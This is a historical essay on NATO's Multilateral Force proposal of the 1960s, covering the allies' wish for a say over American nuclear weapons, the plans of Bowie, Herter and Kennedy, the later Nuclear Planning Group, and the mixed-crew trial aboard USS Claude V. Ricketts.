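# The Multilateral Force and the NATO Nuclear Planning Group: shared control of nuclear weapons, and the consultation that replaced it

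## Why did NATO's non-nuclear members want a say over American nuclear weapons?

The members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) without nuclear weapons relied on American ones for their defence but had very little part in deciding whether or where to fire them. The Multilateral Force (MLF) and the Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) were both responses to this complaint. The MLF was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would own, crew and control together. The United States first raised the idea with its allies in December 1960 and had given it up by the middle of the decade. In December 1966 NATO settled on the far more modest NPG, in which allied defence ministers discuss nuclear policy but cannot block an American decision.

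NATO began in 1949 as a pact for defence against the Soviet Union. By the late 1950s it had 15 members: the United States, Canada and 13 European states. Of these, only the United States and Britain had nuclear weapons until France tested one in 1960. The members' representatives meet in the North Atlantic Council, and an American general, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, would lead their combined forces in a war. The treaty commits each member to help another that comes under attack, but only by "such action as it deems necessary". Michaels (2023), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, reads this clause as neither limiting the weapons a member may choose nor requiring it to consult the others first. The clause also leaves members free to hold back forces they have pledged.

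NATO relied on nuclear weapons because it thought it would lose a war without them. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque 2017) traces this reliance to 1951, when American officials concluded that the Soviet bloc could overwhelm Western Europe with conventional (non-nuclear) forces. The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954, and two months later NATO's military planners wrote that its forces should be able to use them from the start of a war. The strategy of those years, massive retaliation, threatened a nuclear response to almost any Soviet attack. Large armies also cost more than allied governments wanted to pay. In 1959 NATO had the equivalent of about 17 divisions in Central Europe in peacetime, according to *The Great Strategy Debate* (Kugler 1991), and its planners in the 1960s prepared for an attack by about 90.

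### How the United States held its weapons in Europe

In December 1957 the heads of government of all 15 NATO members met in Paris and agreed to stockpile nuclear warheads in Europe. In their communiqué, *International Situation*, they also promised to put intermediate-range missiles at the disposal of NATO's Supreme Commander. The details were to be settled "in agreement with the states directly concerned", so a country could refuse to host them. The planners had ten countries in mind for storage sites. Norway, Denmark and France never took the weapons (Sayle 2020, *A nuclear education*).

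Host countries did not own the American warheads stored on their territory. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, American law had kept nuclear weapons in American hands until the President released them for use in war. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with each host. Under the standard text, American personnel guarded the warheads, and allied forces would employ them under the Supreme Commander's procedures "when the weapons are released by appropriate authority". *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, a U.S. State Department review from February 1961, pointed out that nothing in these agreements committed the United States to hand over the weapons at any particular time. An ally could train its pilots, buy the aircraft and provide land for the bunkers without any promise that the warheads would be released to it.

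President Eisenhower's administration explored giving the Supreme Commander authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, so the requirement for presidential release may have been looser in practice than in law. The allies were unsure whose approval the Supreme Commander needed. In the summer of 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's senior soldier, said that the Supreme Commander needed the unanimous approval of the North Atlantic Council. His defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, thought the President's authority would be enough. According to a Canadian report that Sayle quotes, Strauss admitted that the question "had deliberately been left somewhat vague".

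Some weapons came under a dual-key arrangement. The ally operated the aircraft or missile, the United States kept the warhead, and both had to act before anyone could use the weapon. The best-known were the 104 American Thor and Jupiter intermediate-range missiles that went to Britain, Italy and Turkey at the end of the 1950s. The warheads stayed entirely under American control, but the agreement on the Jupiters in Italy also required the Italian government's consent to their use. Kugler's claim that the missiles stayed entirely under American control is therefore true only of the warheads.

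### The doubt about the American guarantee

For most of the 1950s, few of the countries hosting American nuclear weapons pressed for more say over them. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, a collection of declassified American records, the West German and Italian governments neither objected to the weapons nor asked when or how the Americans might use them.

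In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed that it was on its way to building missiles that could reach North America. Until then, an American president could threaten nuclear war to defend Europe with little fear of a comparable attack on the United States. Afterwards, carrying out that threat would put American cities at risk, and the allies had to ask whether a president would do so to protect their cities.

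In September 1966 Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, described this worry to his superiors in *The Special Committee*. Europeans could not help asking, Hughes (1966) wrote, whether a president would invite retaliation against American cities by using nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on Europe, or after a conventional attack that ordinary armies could not stop. The doubt survived repeated American assurances, partly because Europeans often worried about some future American government that might care less about them, and no sitting president can make promises on behalf of his successors. The paper is an American account of European views, but Hughes wrote it for internal use and had no need to flatter the allies.

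Flexible response made the doubt worse. Under this strategy, which the Kennedy administration urged on NATO from 1961 and the alliance adopted in 1967, NATO would first meet an attack with a similar level of force and turn to nuclear weapons only if that failed. Its main advocate, the defence secretary Robert McNamara, wanted stronger conventional armies so that a president would not have to choose between surrender and all-out nuclear war. He meant to make deterrence more believable, but many Europeans thought the strategy would weaken it. As Kugler describes their view, the Americans seemed to be telling Moscow that they would fight for Europe with armies while neither superpower's homeland came under nuclear attack, which would remove the one risk that might keep the Soviet Union from invading. A long conventional war would in any case be fought on European soil. De Gaulle, the French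 president, voiced such suspicions openly, and many West German officials shared them in private.

McNamara answered that the United States was placing over 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, shorter-range arms meant for the battlefield, and he argued that a country trying to back out of Europe's defense would not do this. The allies replied that most of these could not reach the Soviet Union, and that the long-range weapons that could were all American. General Lauris Norstad, then Supreme Commander, had already asked for several hundred long-range missiles under his own command. Kugler thinks McNamara had much the better analysis and that his critics held to an inflated estimate of Soviet strength. Hughes likewise thought Europeans had an oversimplified faith in strategic weapons, the long-range arms aimed at the enemy's homeland.

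Even an ally that accepted all of McNamara's figures on divisions had reason to want a say in nuclear decisions. Plans under massive retaliation had treated nuclear use as close to automatic, but flexible response made it a judgement to be made during a crisis, and governments with different geography might well disagree about it.

### Getting the weapons used, and getting them stopped

The kind of say an ally wanted depended on which American mistake it feared. An ally that feared the President would hold back wanted a guarantee that the weapons would be fired when it needed them, while one that feared he would fire too readily, or at targets on its own soil, wanted the power to stop him. A government could fear both, and Hughes described West Germany's position in these terms. If the defence near its eastern border collapsed, Soviet forces would quickly occupy its territory, but if the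 two sides exchanged tactical nuclear weapons there, they would devastate the country.

A single rule rarely gives members both a way to prevent nuclear use and assurance that the weapons will be available in their own emergency. If all 15 members had to agree before NATO fired, each could prevent a use that it dreaded, but none could count on the weapons, because any of the other 14 might refuse. As Michaels puts it, fifteen fingers on the nuclear trigger also meant fifteen on the safety catch. If any member could fire alone, each would have that assurance, but none could protect its own territory from a neighbour's decision to fire. Michaels argues that a veto was both good and bad for the Europeans. Their own might restrain the Americans, but an American veto on weapons meant for Europe's defence weakened the threat that protected them.

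In its 1951 talks with the United States, Canada wanted a say in some cases but not others. Canadian officials were ready to promise that the Americans need not consult or even notify them before using bases and airspace in Canada if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO member. They would not give the same permission in advance for a war that began in Asia, which they feared might spread. West German officials faced a harder choice. They wanted a quick decision on using nuclear weapons, because a late one would probably mean fighting, and then nuclear strikes, deep inside Germany. But a quick decision left no time for long discussions among allies, let alone a veto, so they concluded that there were advantages in leaving it to Washington. They still asked to be heard before anyone used a nuclear weapon from or on German soil.

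Under the dual-key arrangement, the host country could stop the use of the missiles or aircraft that its own forces operated, but it could not guarantee their use, because the United States could always keep the warhead. The arrangement also did not cover every American weapon in the country.

The terms "veto" and "consultation" recur throughout the dispute. A veto is one government's right to stop a decision that the others favour. On paper at least, the Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain and the United States a veto each, because neither would use the atomic bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". Consultation is a right to be informed and heard before a decision, with no power to stop it. Under an agreement of 1971, the British prime minister had to consult the West German chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need his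 agreement.

A 1961 dispute with Italy shows how much the difference between a right to consent and a voice in planning could matter. Italy already had the right to consent to the use of the Jupiter missiles, and it wanted the same right over the other American nuclear weapons on its territory. In a U.S. State Department telegram (1961), officials told the embassy in Rome to resist. They reasoned that no other stockpile agreement contained such a clause, that other allies might demand the same treatment, and that the physical controls needed to make it effective could slow NATO's response in an emergency. The embassy could instead offer a sentence saying that the Supreme Commander's procedures would follow approved NATO plans, on the theory that Italy had a voice in those plans.

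The Italians were not satisfied, and by September the ambassador, G. Frederick Reinhardt, had come round to their side. In a cable to the U.S. State Department (1961), he agreed with Norstad that the United States could not legitimately deny the request. He also passed on a softer wording that Norstad favoured, in which "consultation" could replace Italy's "agreement" in the missile agreement. Italy would then have had a right to be heard but no veto. According to Michaels, Washington gave way soon afterwards. His general account of American policy explains that it had held out because the United States would not let one or more allies veto nuclear use, above all if the Soviet Union struck first and there were only minutes to respond.

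### Status

Hughes named status, or prestige, as the second basic motive, after security. He wrote that a national nuclear force conferred it most obviously, but that a share in a joint force, or in a planning body with real control over targets and conditions of use, would also confer some. The French said openly that prestige was among their reasons for building a bomb. In 1959, before they had tested one, they refused to store American warheads until their wish to share in worldwide strategic planning was satisfied, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the dispute, and the Americans moved their squadrons out of France. West Germany, which had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, was the only one of the alliance's four leading powers without a nuclear role, though its officials spoke of this with restraint. Kugler also finds that symbols mattered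 to the allies as much as operational details, because their lack of command over the long-range weapons marked them as junior members whose interests might come second.

It is hard to say how much of any government's demand came from fear and how much from a desire for rank. Hughes admitted this, and observed that most countries would stress security when they explained themselves. The allies also wanted different things. Hughes thought Italy wanted above all to belong to whatever important body NATO might create. In the mid-1950s, some in the Danish government did not want a say at all, because it carried a heavy responsibility and because voters who learned that Denmark could influence a nuclear decision would press their ministers to oppose it. By 1966 the Berlin crisis had passed and a Soviet attack seemed unlikely to most Europeans. Hughes judged that West Germany was then the only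 ally still actively seeking a larger nuclear role.

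## What was the Multilateral Force, and where did the idea come from?

The Multilateral Force grew out of a general's request for missiles. In *General Operational Requirement for ACE IRBM Weapon Systems*, Norstad (1958) asked NATO's senior military panel for a better missile than the Thor and Jupiter, which had not all reached Europe yet. He wanted a ballistic missile that could destroy military targets up to 1,500 nautical miles away, survive a surprise attack and fire within five minutes of an order, and he wanted it in service by 1963. He left open where NATO should base it, listing options that ranged from hardened sites and trucks to barges and coastal ships.

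At a meeting in October 1960, Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's defense secretary, told the President that Norstad needed missiles to replace his strike planes. One of Gates's assistants added that short-range Soviet missiles could now destroy the planes' bases. By then Norstad had asked for 300 missiles by 1965, with the first 80 in 1963, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that meeting.

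Missiles with this range could hit Soviet territory, so it mattered a great deal which countries owned them. According to the editors' notes to *Letter From the Supreme Allied Commander, Europe (Norstad) to President Eisenhower* (1960), Gates gave NATO's defence ministers two choices in April 1960. The United States could build the missiles and deploy them under Norstad's control, as Gates preferred, or help the Europeans build them jointly.

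Some officials in Washington doubted the military case. Norstad told the North Atlantic Council in June that his forces must be able to react within two to five minutes of a warning. A critic in the U.S. State Department pointed out that missiles able to survive a first strike would not need to be fired so quickly. That summer the Americans asked NATO for more time, and the envoy who delivered the request admitted in a State Department cable that it reversed what Washington had told the allies on 8 June.

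### Bowie's two stages

Meanwhile Robert Bowie was writing a report for the secretary of state, Christian Herter. Bowie was a Harvard professor who had run the State Department's policy planning staff until 1957, and Herter wanted his ideas for a ten-year plan that NATO had decided to draw up. Bowie's *The North Atlantic Nations* (1960), finished in August, covered subjects from trade to aid for poor countries, and its chapter on defence contained the plan that became the Multilateral Force.

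Bowie thought doubt about the American guarantee was one reason Britain and France were spending heavily on their own bombs, and he did not expect more promises to remove that doubt. He argued that Europeans needed a nuclear force under their own control that no single country could use alone.

At first, the United States would put submarines armed with Polaris, the navy's new nuclear missile, under the Supreme Commander's full control in peace as well as war. There might be 12 or 14 of these submarines by the mid-1960s, with American crews. If the Soviet Union launched a large nuclear attack on NATO territory, the Supreme Commander could fire the missiles on his own authority. In other cases the North Atlantic Council would decide, and the United States would commit to following its decision but keep the right to fire the missiles without NATO's approval.

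After some years, a second force with about 200 missiles would take over, and the members would own, pay for and crew it together. The same firing rules could apply. Americans might still have custody of the warheads, but only to keep the design secret. Washington would promise in advance to release the warheads whenever NATO's procedures required it, so the United States would have no veto in Bowie's version.

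Bowie insisted on mixed manning because he feared that if one country supplied a submarine's whole crew, its government could order the submarine home and immediately have its own nuclear force, even though the vessel formally belonged to NATO. He did not think joint ownership or a joint command would prevent this, so he wanted several nationalities on every vessel, including among the men who fired the missiles. He thought the United States should not agree to the force if the Europeans refused mixed crews.

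He wanted the missiles at sea because an enemy would struggle to find them there and no country would have to host them. On land, a host might claim a special veto, and launchers moving along European roads would alarm the public. He tied the offer to an increase in NATO's conventional forces to around 30 divisions. He also advised his government not to plead for the scheme, because the joint force would arrive too late to close any gap in missiles. In his view the Americans would be doing the allies a favour and should bargain accordingly.

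Eisenhower heard the plan from Bowie on 16 August and liked it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he expected more trouble from Congress than from the Europeans, and said he would be ready to battle de Gaulle over the plan if it looked reasonable. He later described the mixed crews to Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary general, as a sort of Foreign Legion loyal to NATO.

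The Defense Department strongly opposed making mixed crews a requirement. At the October meeting Gates raised differences of national psychology and religion, and said he would accept a few foreign riders on each boat. Livingston Merchant, a senior State Department official, replied that his department only wanted to mix compatible nationalities. Eisenhower wondered whether one submarine might have a Dutch crew and another a German one, the arrangement Bowie had set out to avoid. The departments settled on mixed manning "to the extent considered operationally feasible" by the Supreme Commander. This got the plan through, but it left the main safeguard against a breakup of the force to his judgement.

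### Herter's offer of December 1960

By November Kennedy had won the election and Eisenhower had two months left in office. Herter hesitated to make a firm proposal that the next government might disown. Gates and the military chiefs wanted one, and Eisenhower said he wanted to leave a legacy of his administration's best ideas, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960). Reactions in Europe then gave the Americans reason for caution. The Germans welcomed the plan, the French had reservations, and the British hoped the Americans would not present it in any detail. The Americans decided to put the permanent force forward as a concept for study, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 468th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1960).

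Herter read his statement to the North Atlantic Council on 16 December, and the State Department's *Airgram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* (1960) preserves the text. The United States would commit five Polaris submarines to NATO before the end of 1963, under the existing procedures for American weapons. It expected the allies to contribute about 100 more missiles, to meet Norstad's needs through 1964, and offered to sell them Polaris. The allies' missiles would go into a new force, preferably at sea, with "multilateral ownership, financing and control". The five submarines would join this force once it existed, but the United States would keep custody of their warheads. Herter said only that NATO would have to develop a suitable formula for deciding who would give the order to fire.

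Accounts of the offer usually say that the five submarines carried 80 missiles, or 16 each. Censors removed a short passage from Herter's text just after the words "five Polaris submarines", but *North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, a summary of the meeting in the journal *International Organization*, confirms the figure. Gates estimated that the five submarines and their missiles would cost about $750 million. One of his officials thought the allies' 100 missiles might cost $300–400 million if they went on coastal steamers.

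The United States gave up very little by making this offer. Gates assured his colleagues that the submarines would stay under American control until the allies agreed to the 100 missiles, and the British government told the House of Lords that control arrangements would not change (Hansard, 1960). All eleven foreign ministers who spoke after Herter welcomed his proposals. But according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting*, most were particularly pleased with the submarines and with a separate promise to keep American warheads in the NATO area, and all mentioned how complex a joint force would be. They passed the idea to their ambassadors for study, and the communiqué listed it as a "U.S. suggestion" (NATO, 1960). Two years later TIME, in *The Allies*, observed that Europe had made no attempt to devise a plan.

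### Kennedy's conditions

Kennedy kept the idea but gave it low priority. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, reviewed NATO policy for him, and in April 1961 Kennedy approved the instructions printed as the State Department's *Policy Directive*. The United States would commit the five submarines for the life of the alliance, this time without expecting the allies to buy missiles in return. It would discuss a joint force only if the Europeans wanted one, and only after they had completed a build-up of conventional forces planned for 1962 to 1966. No ally could own or control medium-range missiles by itself, and money for the fleet could not come from conventional programmes. Kennedy also disagreed with Bowie about the veto, and the directive treated American control over any nuclear use by other countries' forces in Europe as most important.

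In Ottawa in May 1961, President Kennedy spoke publicly of "eventually establishing" a NATO missile fleet that would be "truly multilateral in ownership and control", according to a newspaper report held by the Bentley Historical Library. General Norstad, who had first proposed the idea, however, preferred that the United States provide all the submarine missiles, 150 to 180 of them, while the Europeans ran lighter mobile missiles on land, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. In the State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)*, Washington suggested an initial limit of about 200 missiles for the joint force and still insisted on a parallel build-up of conventional forces.

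The plan revived in December 1962 at Nassau in the Bahamas, where Kennedy agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles and the two governments endorsed a multilateral force. In February 1963 Kennedy sent Merchant, with Gerard Smith of the State Department and Admiral John Lee, to sound out European governments.

### The fleet of 1963

Merchant's instructions now favoured surface ships over submarines. Submarines ran on nuclear reactors, and some officials feared that foreign crews would learn American reactor secrets. John McCone, the director of the CIA, doubted that this danger was significant, although in 1960, as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, he had opposed sharing submarine reactors with the allies. Other arguments for surface ships were that NATO could have them earlier and train crews for them more easily, and that European shipyards could build them, while only American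 yards could build the submarines.

The cost argument is less clear. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from February 1963, Merchant gave Kennedy a working estimate of $1.8 billion for eight submarines and a little more for 25 surface ships. The submarines would carry 16 missiles each, or 128 in total, at about $14 million per missile. The ships would carry 200 missiles, at a little over $9 million each.

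*Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described about 200 Polaris missiles on 25 or more vessels, probably redesigned cargo ships, which would belong either to NATO or to a consortium of the participating members. The United States was prepared to contribute substantial money and manpower, according to February talking points held by the National Security Archive (1963). The published records of Kennedy's planning meetings that February include neither the amount each country would pay nor a limit on any one nation's share of the ownership or the crews.

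| | Bowie's plan, August 1960 | Herter's offer, December 1960 | American design, early 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | Submarines | Five American submarines, then allied vessels of no fixed type | 25 or more surface ships |
| Missiles | About 200 | 80 American, about 100 allied | About 200 |
| Crews | Mixed on every vessel | Mixed as far as the Supreme Commander found feasible | Mixed |
| Who decides to fire | Supreme Commander after a major nuclear attack, otherwise the Council | A formula for NATO to develop | All participants, by unanimity |

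The obvious objection to surface ships was that they are easier to find than submarines, but this did not much trouble Kennedy. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* from the same month, he remarked that the recent pursuit of the Anzoátegui, a hijacked Venezuelan freighter, suggested that a fleet of missile ships would be hard to track.

Kennedy was surprised to learn that the fleet would require a change in the law on custody of warheads. His advisers wanted the United States to exercise control only at the top, as the other members would, and to give up its separate custody of the warheads at lower levels. They thought the plan would otherwise lose much of its political appeal. Kennedy at first preferred to leave the law alone, but he appeared to accept their argument that Congress might agree to change it as long as every member, including the United States, had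 to consent to firing.

### What the fleet was supposed to achieve

American officials expected the fleet to reassure the allies, discourage national nuclear arsenals, bind West Germany to the West and help Western Europe unite. These aims required different things of its design.

An ally that doubted the President's nerve would gain little from missiles that he could still refuse to fire. Bowie had avoided this problem by leaving out the veto. Kennedy wondered whether the fleet could attract anyone while the United States kept its veto, but he saw no justification for giving it up. Walt Rostow, who ran policy planning at the State Department, told him that the Germans did not see control as urgent. Rostow said they trusted the Americans more than the British, French or Italians, and wanted an arrangement that would keep the United States tied to them. If he was right, American sailors and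 money in a joint fleet might reassure Germany even if the United States kept its veto.

To discourage national arsenals, the fleet had to be one that no single member could break up, so every redesign kept joint ownership and mixed crews. It also had to be attractive enough for governments to give up their own forces. In a 1991 foreword, Bowie recalled assuming that skilful diplomacy could bring in the British and, after de Gaulle, perhaps even the French. The plan depended heavily on this assumption because Britain and France were the two countries in Europe that already had nuclear weapons. By February 1963, Kennedy's impression was that the British did not favour the fleet and the French were clearly against it.

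West Germany had been only one of Bowie's concerns, but it dominated the discussion in 1963. Secretary of State Rusk told Kennedy that the problem "came right out of Germany", and that without an American initiative they could expect France and Germany to collaborate more closely. Merchant believed the Germans would pay a lot of money for first-class citizenship in the alliance. That required a fleet in which they had the same standing as everyone else, which was hard to reconcile with American guards on every warhead.

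Supporting European integration meant designing a fleet that the United States could one day leave. Bowie would have let the European Community organise the force if it met his conditions, and he hoped it would become a European deterrent as the Community grew into a political body. But by Rostow's account, the Germans wanted to join the fleet to keep the Americans in Europe, so they had little reason to welcome a plan for the Americans to leave.

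### Supporters and doubters

Merchant, Smith and Rostow made the case for the fleet within Kennedy's government, and Rusk gave them modest support. He accepted that nothing could be done if the Europeans were not interested, but he thought the stakes were high enough that Washington had to try. Merchant was not optimistic. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, saw obvious dangers in relaxing the American monopoly, but he could not imagine the Europeans leaving everything in American hands ten years later. Charles Bohlen, the ambassador in Paris, expected the scheme to collapse unless Washington gave way on control.

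The most important sceptic was President Kennedy. He feared tying the United States to a project that might fail, and suspected that the Germans would lose interest once they saw how little they were getting for their money. He told Merchant not to oversell the fleet. He also asked for a fallback that would combine more consultation and representation for the allies, which Acheson favoured, with national forces assigned to NATO. This fallback was closer than the fleet to what NATO settled on in 1966.

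Bowie later blamed the plan's troubles on confused policy under Kennedy and Johnson, who he thought lacked Eisenhower's conviction. But Bowie was defending his own plan, and Eisenhower left office before he had to negotiate it.

Merchant's tour did not bring in the whole alliance. The Press' *N.A.T.O. Force Opposed* (1963) reported that Canada's prime minister, Lester Pearson, told his parliament in June 1963 that he thought it unlikely Canada would wish to take part. The interested governments then formed a working group in Paris, which faced the legal, technical, financial and political problems that Herter had left for NATO to solve, including how to decide to fire.

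The group also approved a trial of a mixed crew on an American guided-missile destroyer. Rusk reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that West Germany, Britain, Italy, Greece and Turkey wanted to join the Americans on board. The Dutch, who had entered the Paris talks only that week, were still considering it, and the Belgians had declined. Italy's answer pleased Rusk most, because he took it to mean that the Socialists in its coalition had agreed.

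## Could sailors from several navies run one missile ship?

Bowie wanted mixed crews so that no government could order a ship home and keep its missiles. Naval officers doubted whether men from several navies could run a warship together at all. From the middle of 1964 to the end of 1965, the United States tried it on a guided-missile destroyer, the USS Claude V. Ricketts, with sailors from six allied navies serving beside Americans. The trial showed that a mixed crew could run one ship in peacetime, but it could not show whether such a crew would stop a government from taking a ship.

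### Why mix the crews

Mixed manning added a physical obstacle to seizing a ship, since a government might ignore the legal claims of joint ownership in a crisis. A captain secretly ordered home by his own government would need the cooperation of the men in the engine room, on the bridge and in the missile crew, many of whom would answer to other governments. A country that left the fleet could recall its sailors, but it would not get a ship with a working crew.

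This protection depended on mixing nationalities within each department. If every engineer on a ship came from one country, that country could disable the ship and would need fewer accomplices to steal it. According to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*, an article on a website for former crew of the destroyer Ricketts, no nation was supposed to provide more than 40 per cent of any department. The Americans cannot have kept to this limit in every department of the Ricketts, because they made up about half the crew. The rule may have covered only the other nations, or it may have described the balance planners wanted in the real fleet.

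Eisenhower's idea of crews loyal to NATO persisted into March 1963, when The Press reported that the crews would lose their national identities and join a NATO legion with its own uniform and flag. A sailor who felt he served NATO might be less willing to obey an improper order from his own country.

Mixed crews made it hard for one government to take over a ship but easy for one to disrupt it. If a member objected to firing, its sailors could refuse to work or damage equipment. De Gaulle considered the problem as the leader of a country with its own weapons. According to Cumplido Muñoz (2017), in *La Fuerza Multilateral y la multiplicidad nuclear en la OTAN (1960-1965)*, he said in January 1963 that France might in theory take back its forces from a multilateral force in an emergency, but that pulling them out of the tangle of connections could paralyse them just when they had to act.

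As a safeguard beyond the mixed crews, the working group in Paris agreed that an American officer on each ship would be in charge of the missiles' security codes and maintenance, so a government that seized a ship might still have been unable to fire its missiles. The group also planned one base in the Mediterranean and another in the Atlantic. A mixed crew would have been little protection there if the host country had sent its own troops aboard.

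### How the trial came about

The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed mixed crews from the start. According to Cumplido Muñoz, they argued in 1960 that international crews were impractical and that shared ownership would complicate running the fleet and deciding to fire. They preferred to put the Europeans' own nuclear forces under NATO's command, but Eisenhower overruled them. In 1962 McNamara asked the navy to study the question again. Vice Admiral Claude Ricketts led the study, which concluded in June that a multilateral naval force was workable.

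Kennedy wanted to try the idea on a real ship. In July 1963 Bundy (1963), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*, passed on his request for a study of an experimental mixed crew in the Sixth Fleet, the American fleet in the Mediterranean. The experiment would test whether mixed manning worked and show that the United States was still interested in the plan. These purposes could conflict, since finding serious problems would have made the plan less attractive. George Ball, the under secretary of state, supported the experiment but advised Kennedy that it would be better politically if the Germans or Italians proposed it.

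At the end of August Kennedy authorised his officials to sound out the interested governments. The Paris group's military subgroup approved the trial in October, and the White House gave the final go-ahead on 20 January 1964, according to a note on Rusk's memorandum. The navy provided the USS Biddle, a destroyer commissioned in 1962. Admiral Ricketts died on 6 July 1964, just as the trial was beginning, and the navy renamed the ship after him three weeks later.

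### Life on the Ricketts

The first foreigner, a member of the Royal Navy, joined the ship in June 1964. Officers came first to prepare for the sailors from their own countries. By November the crew was about 95 per cent complete, according to *Destroyer with a Mixed Crew* (1964), a report in the American forces' newspaper Stars and Stripes. Its figures for the full crew match those in the caption to a Wikimedia Commons photograph, *NATO sailors on USS Claude V. Ricketts (DDG-5) in 1965*, except for the number of West German sailors.

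| Navy | Officers | Enlisted men |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 164 |
| West Germany | 2 | 47 (Stars and Stripes) or 40 (Wikimedia Commons) |
| Italy | 2 | 30 |
| Greece | 2 | 24 |
| Britain | 2 | 24 |
| Netherlands | 1 | 17 |
| Turkey | 1 | 10 |

Cumplido Muñoz gives slightly different totals of 8 American officers, 14 allied officers and 166 allied sailors. The Turks seem to have left early. One American sailor recalls on The Big Nickel that he came aboard in February 1965 to replace one of them, and a newspaper report that July listed only the other six nationalities.

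The Ricketts remained a United States Navy ship and took part in normal fleet operations. Its captain and second-in-command were American. The foreign sailors had to speak English to join. Some trained in their own countries or at American navy schools, and on board they spent several weeks working beside the Americans they would replace.

The navy mixed nationalities on watch and in the living quarters. An Italian officer might be in charge of a watch on the bridge, with a Dutch deputy, a German at the helm and a British boatswain's mate. A photograph in the National Maritime Museum, taken in the summer of 1965, shows a Royal Navy engineer on watch at the main control panel in the engine room. Men slept in their division's quarters, so some compartments housed seven nationalities. Italian and Dutch cooks added their own dishes to the menu, and the library stocked books and magazines from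 every participating country.

Pay was more awkward. All the sailors were paid in dollars, but each man's country set his rate, so two men could do the same job on the same watch for different wages. American warships were dry, so the allied sailors received a few extra cents a day in place of the alcohol allowance they would have had in their own navies.

When a sailor broke the rules, the captain dealt with the case together with the senior officer from that sailor's country, which was a practical way around the differences between the navies' rules. A permanent fleet would have needed a firmer arrangement, because a serious crime aboard a jointly owned ship would have raised the question of whose law applied.

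The trial therefore fell some way short of the NATO legion The Press had described. The allied sailors still belonged to their own navies, which set their pay and shared responsibility for disciplining them. If the captain and a sailor's government had come into conflict, the sailor would have had strong reasons to follow his government.

### The results

In February 1965 the Ricketts left for a five-month tour of European waters, calling at ports in Italy, Greece, England, the Netherlands and Germany. The captain, Commander Thomas Fortson, said on his return that he had thought mixed manning "militarily feasible" before he sailed and was now even more convinced. In The Press' *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965), the reporter took the crew's high spirits as a sign that the ship had no morale problems, but the sailors may also have been cheerful because they were home.

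The trial ended in December. In the official verdict, Paul Nitze, the secretary of the navy, said that the aim had been to show that men of different nations could handle a complex ship smoothly and effectively, and that this had been "singularly achieved". Fortson was judging his own ship and Nitze his own service, so neither was a neutral witness. But in the main scholarly study, *'In Common Cause'*, Priest (2005) also considers the demonstration a considerable success, though he points to the difficulties the ship's officers had to overcome and to long-term disadvantages inherent in manning a ship this way.

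The navy also gave the experiment favourable conditions. Half the crew came from one navy, the ship had already been in service for two years, and the allies had to find only about 150 men who spoke English. A fleet of 25 ships would have needed many times that number for years. One ship's success over 18 months is good evidence that mixed manning was possible, but much weaker evidence that navies could sustain it on that scale.

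### Cost, vulnerability and secrecy

Some critics were scornful of mixed crews. Field Marshal Montgomery told the House of Lords that the idea was "utter and complete poppycock", according to Time, and that one might as well man a ship with a party of politicians. The Ricketts, a destroyer with a mixed crew, was good evidence against his view, but it was less useful for answering objections to the fleet's cost, vulnerability and security.

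British officials expected shared ownership to make the ships more expensive. Time's *Multibafflement* reported that some allied statesmen warned that paying for the fleet would stop them from strengthening their conventional forces, which Washington was also asking them to do. It also reported that West Germany had committed to paying 40 per cent of the cost. The Paris group later settled on 35 per cent each for West Germany and the United States, 15 for Italy, 10 for Britain and 5 for the Netherlands.

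The fleet would also have taken skilled men away from national navies. In July 1964 a British MP asked how many sailors a 10 per cent share would take from the Royal Navy, and how many of them would be technically trained. The government could not give a number, but it expected a balanced contribution to include a good many technically trained officers and skilled men (Hansard, 1964). Advocates claimed that crews would be easier to train for surface ships than for submarines. That was a good reason to choose surface ships, but navies would still have lost the technicians they contributed.

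In April 1963, Kennedy asked the US Navy how well the fleet would survive a Soviet attack. The navy concluded that the Soviet Union would destroy at most seven ships. If it was right, at least 18 ships with 144 missiles would have survived. The Paris group also hoped that merchant hulls would let the ships pass unnoticed on trade routes.

Notes kept by the Italian institute IAI (1963) from seminars in Los Angeles suggest that the greater vulnerability of surface ships would be easier to accept if the fleet fired in the first wave, at military targets. But firing in the first wave would require a very quick decision, which would be difficult because the American design required every participant to agree.

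The British also feared that the fleet would pass nuclear knowledge, technology or weapons to countries that did not have them. Kennedy's 1963 study covered this danger too, and the navy's answer was to strengthen the coding systems. Stronger codes, with an American officer in charge of them on each ship, might have kept the secrets safe. But this arrangement would also have kept separate American control aboard every ship, which Kennedy's advisers had warned would make the plan much less appealing.

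### What the trial could not test

The Ricketts carried anti-aircraft and anti-submarine missiles but no Polaris, so the trial could not show how a mixed crew would guard long-range nuclear missiles or prepare to fire them. It also did not test the theory behind mixed manning. The allied governments had agreed to lend their men to a ship under American command, so the trial did not show what German or Italian sailors would do if their government told them to disobey the captain. Living and working together for 18 months might have made the men more willing to resist such an order, but a friendly training cruise is a poor guide to how they would have behaved in a nuclear crisis.

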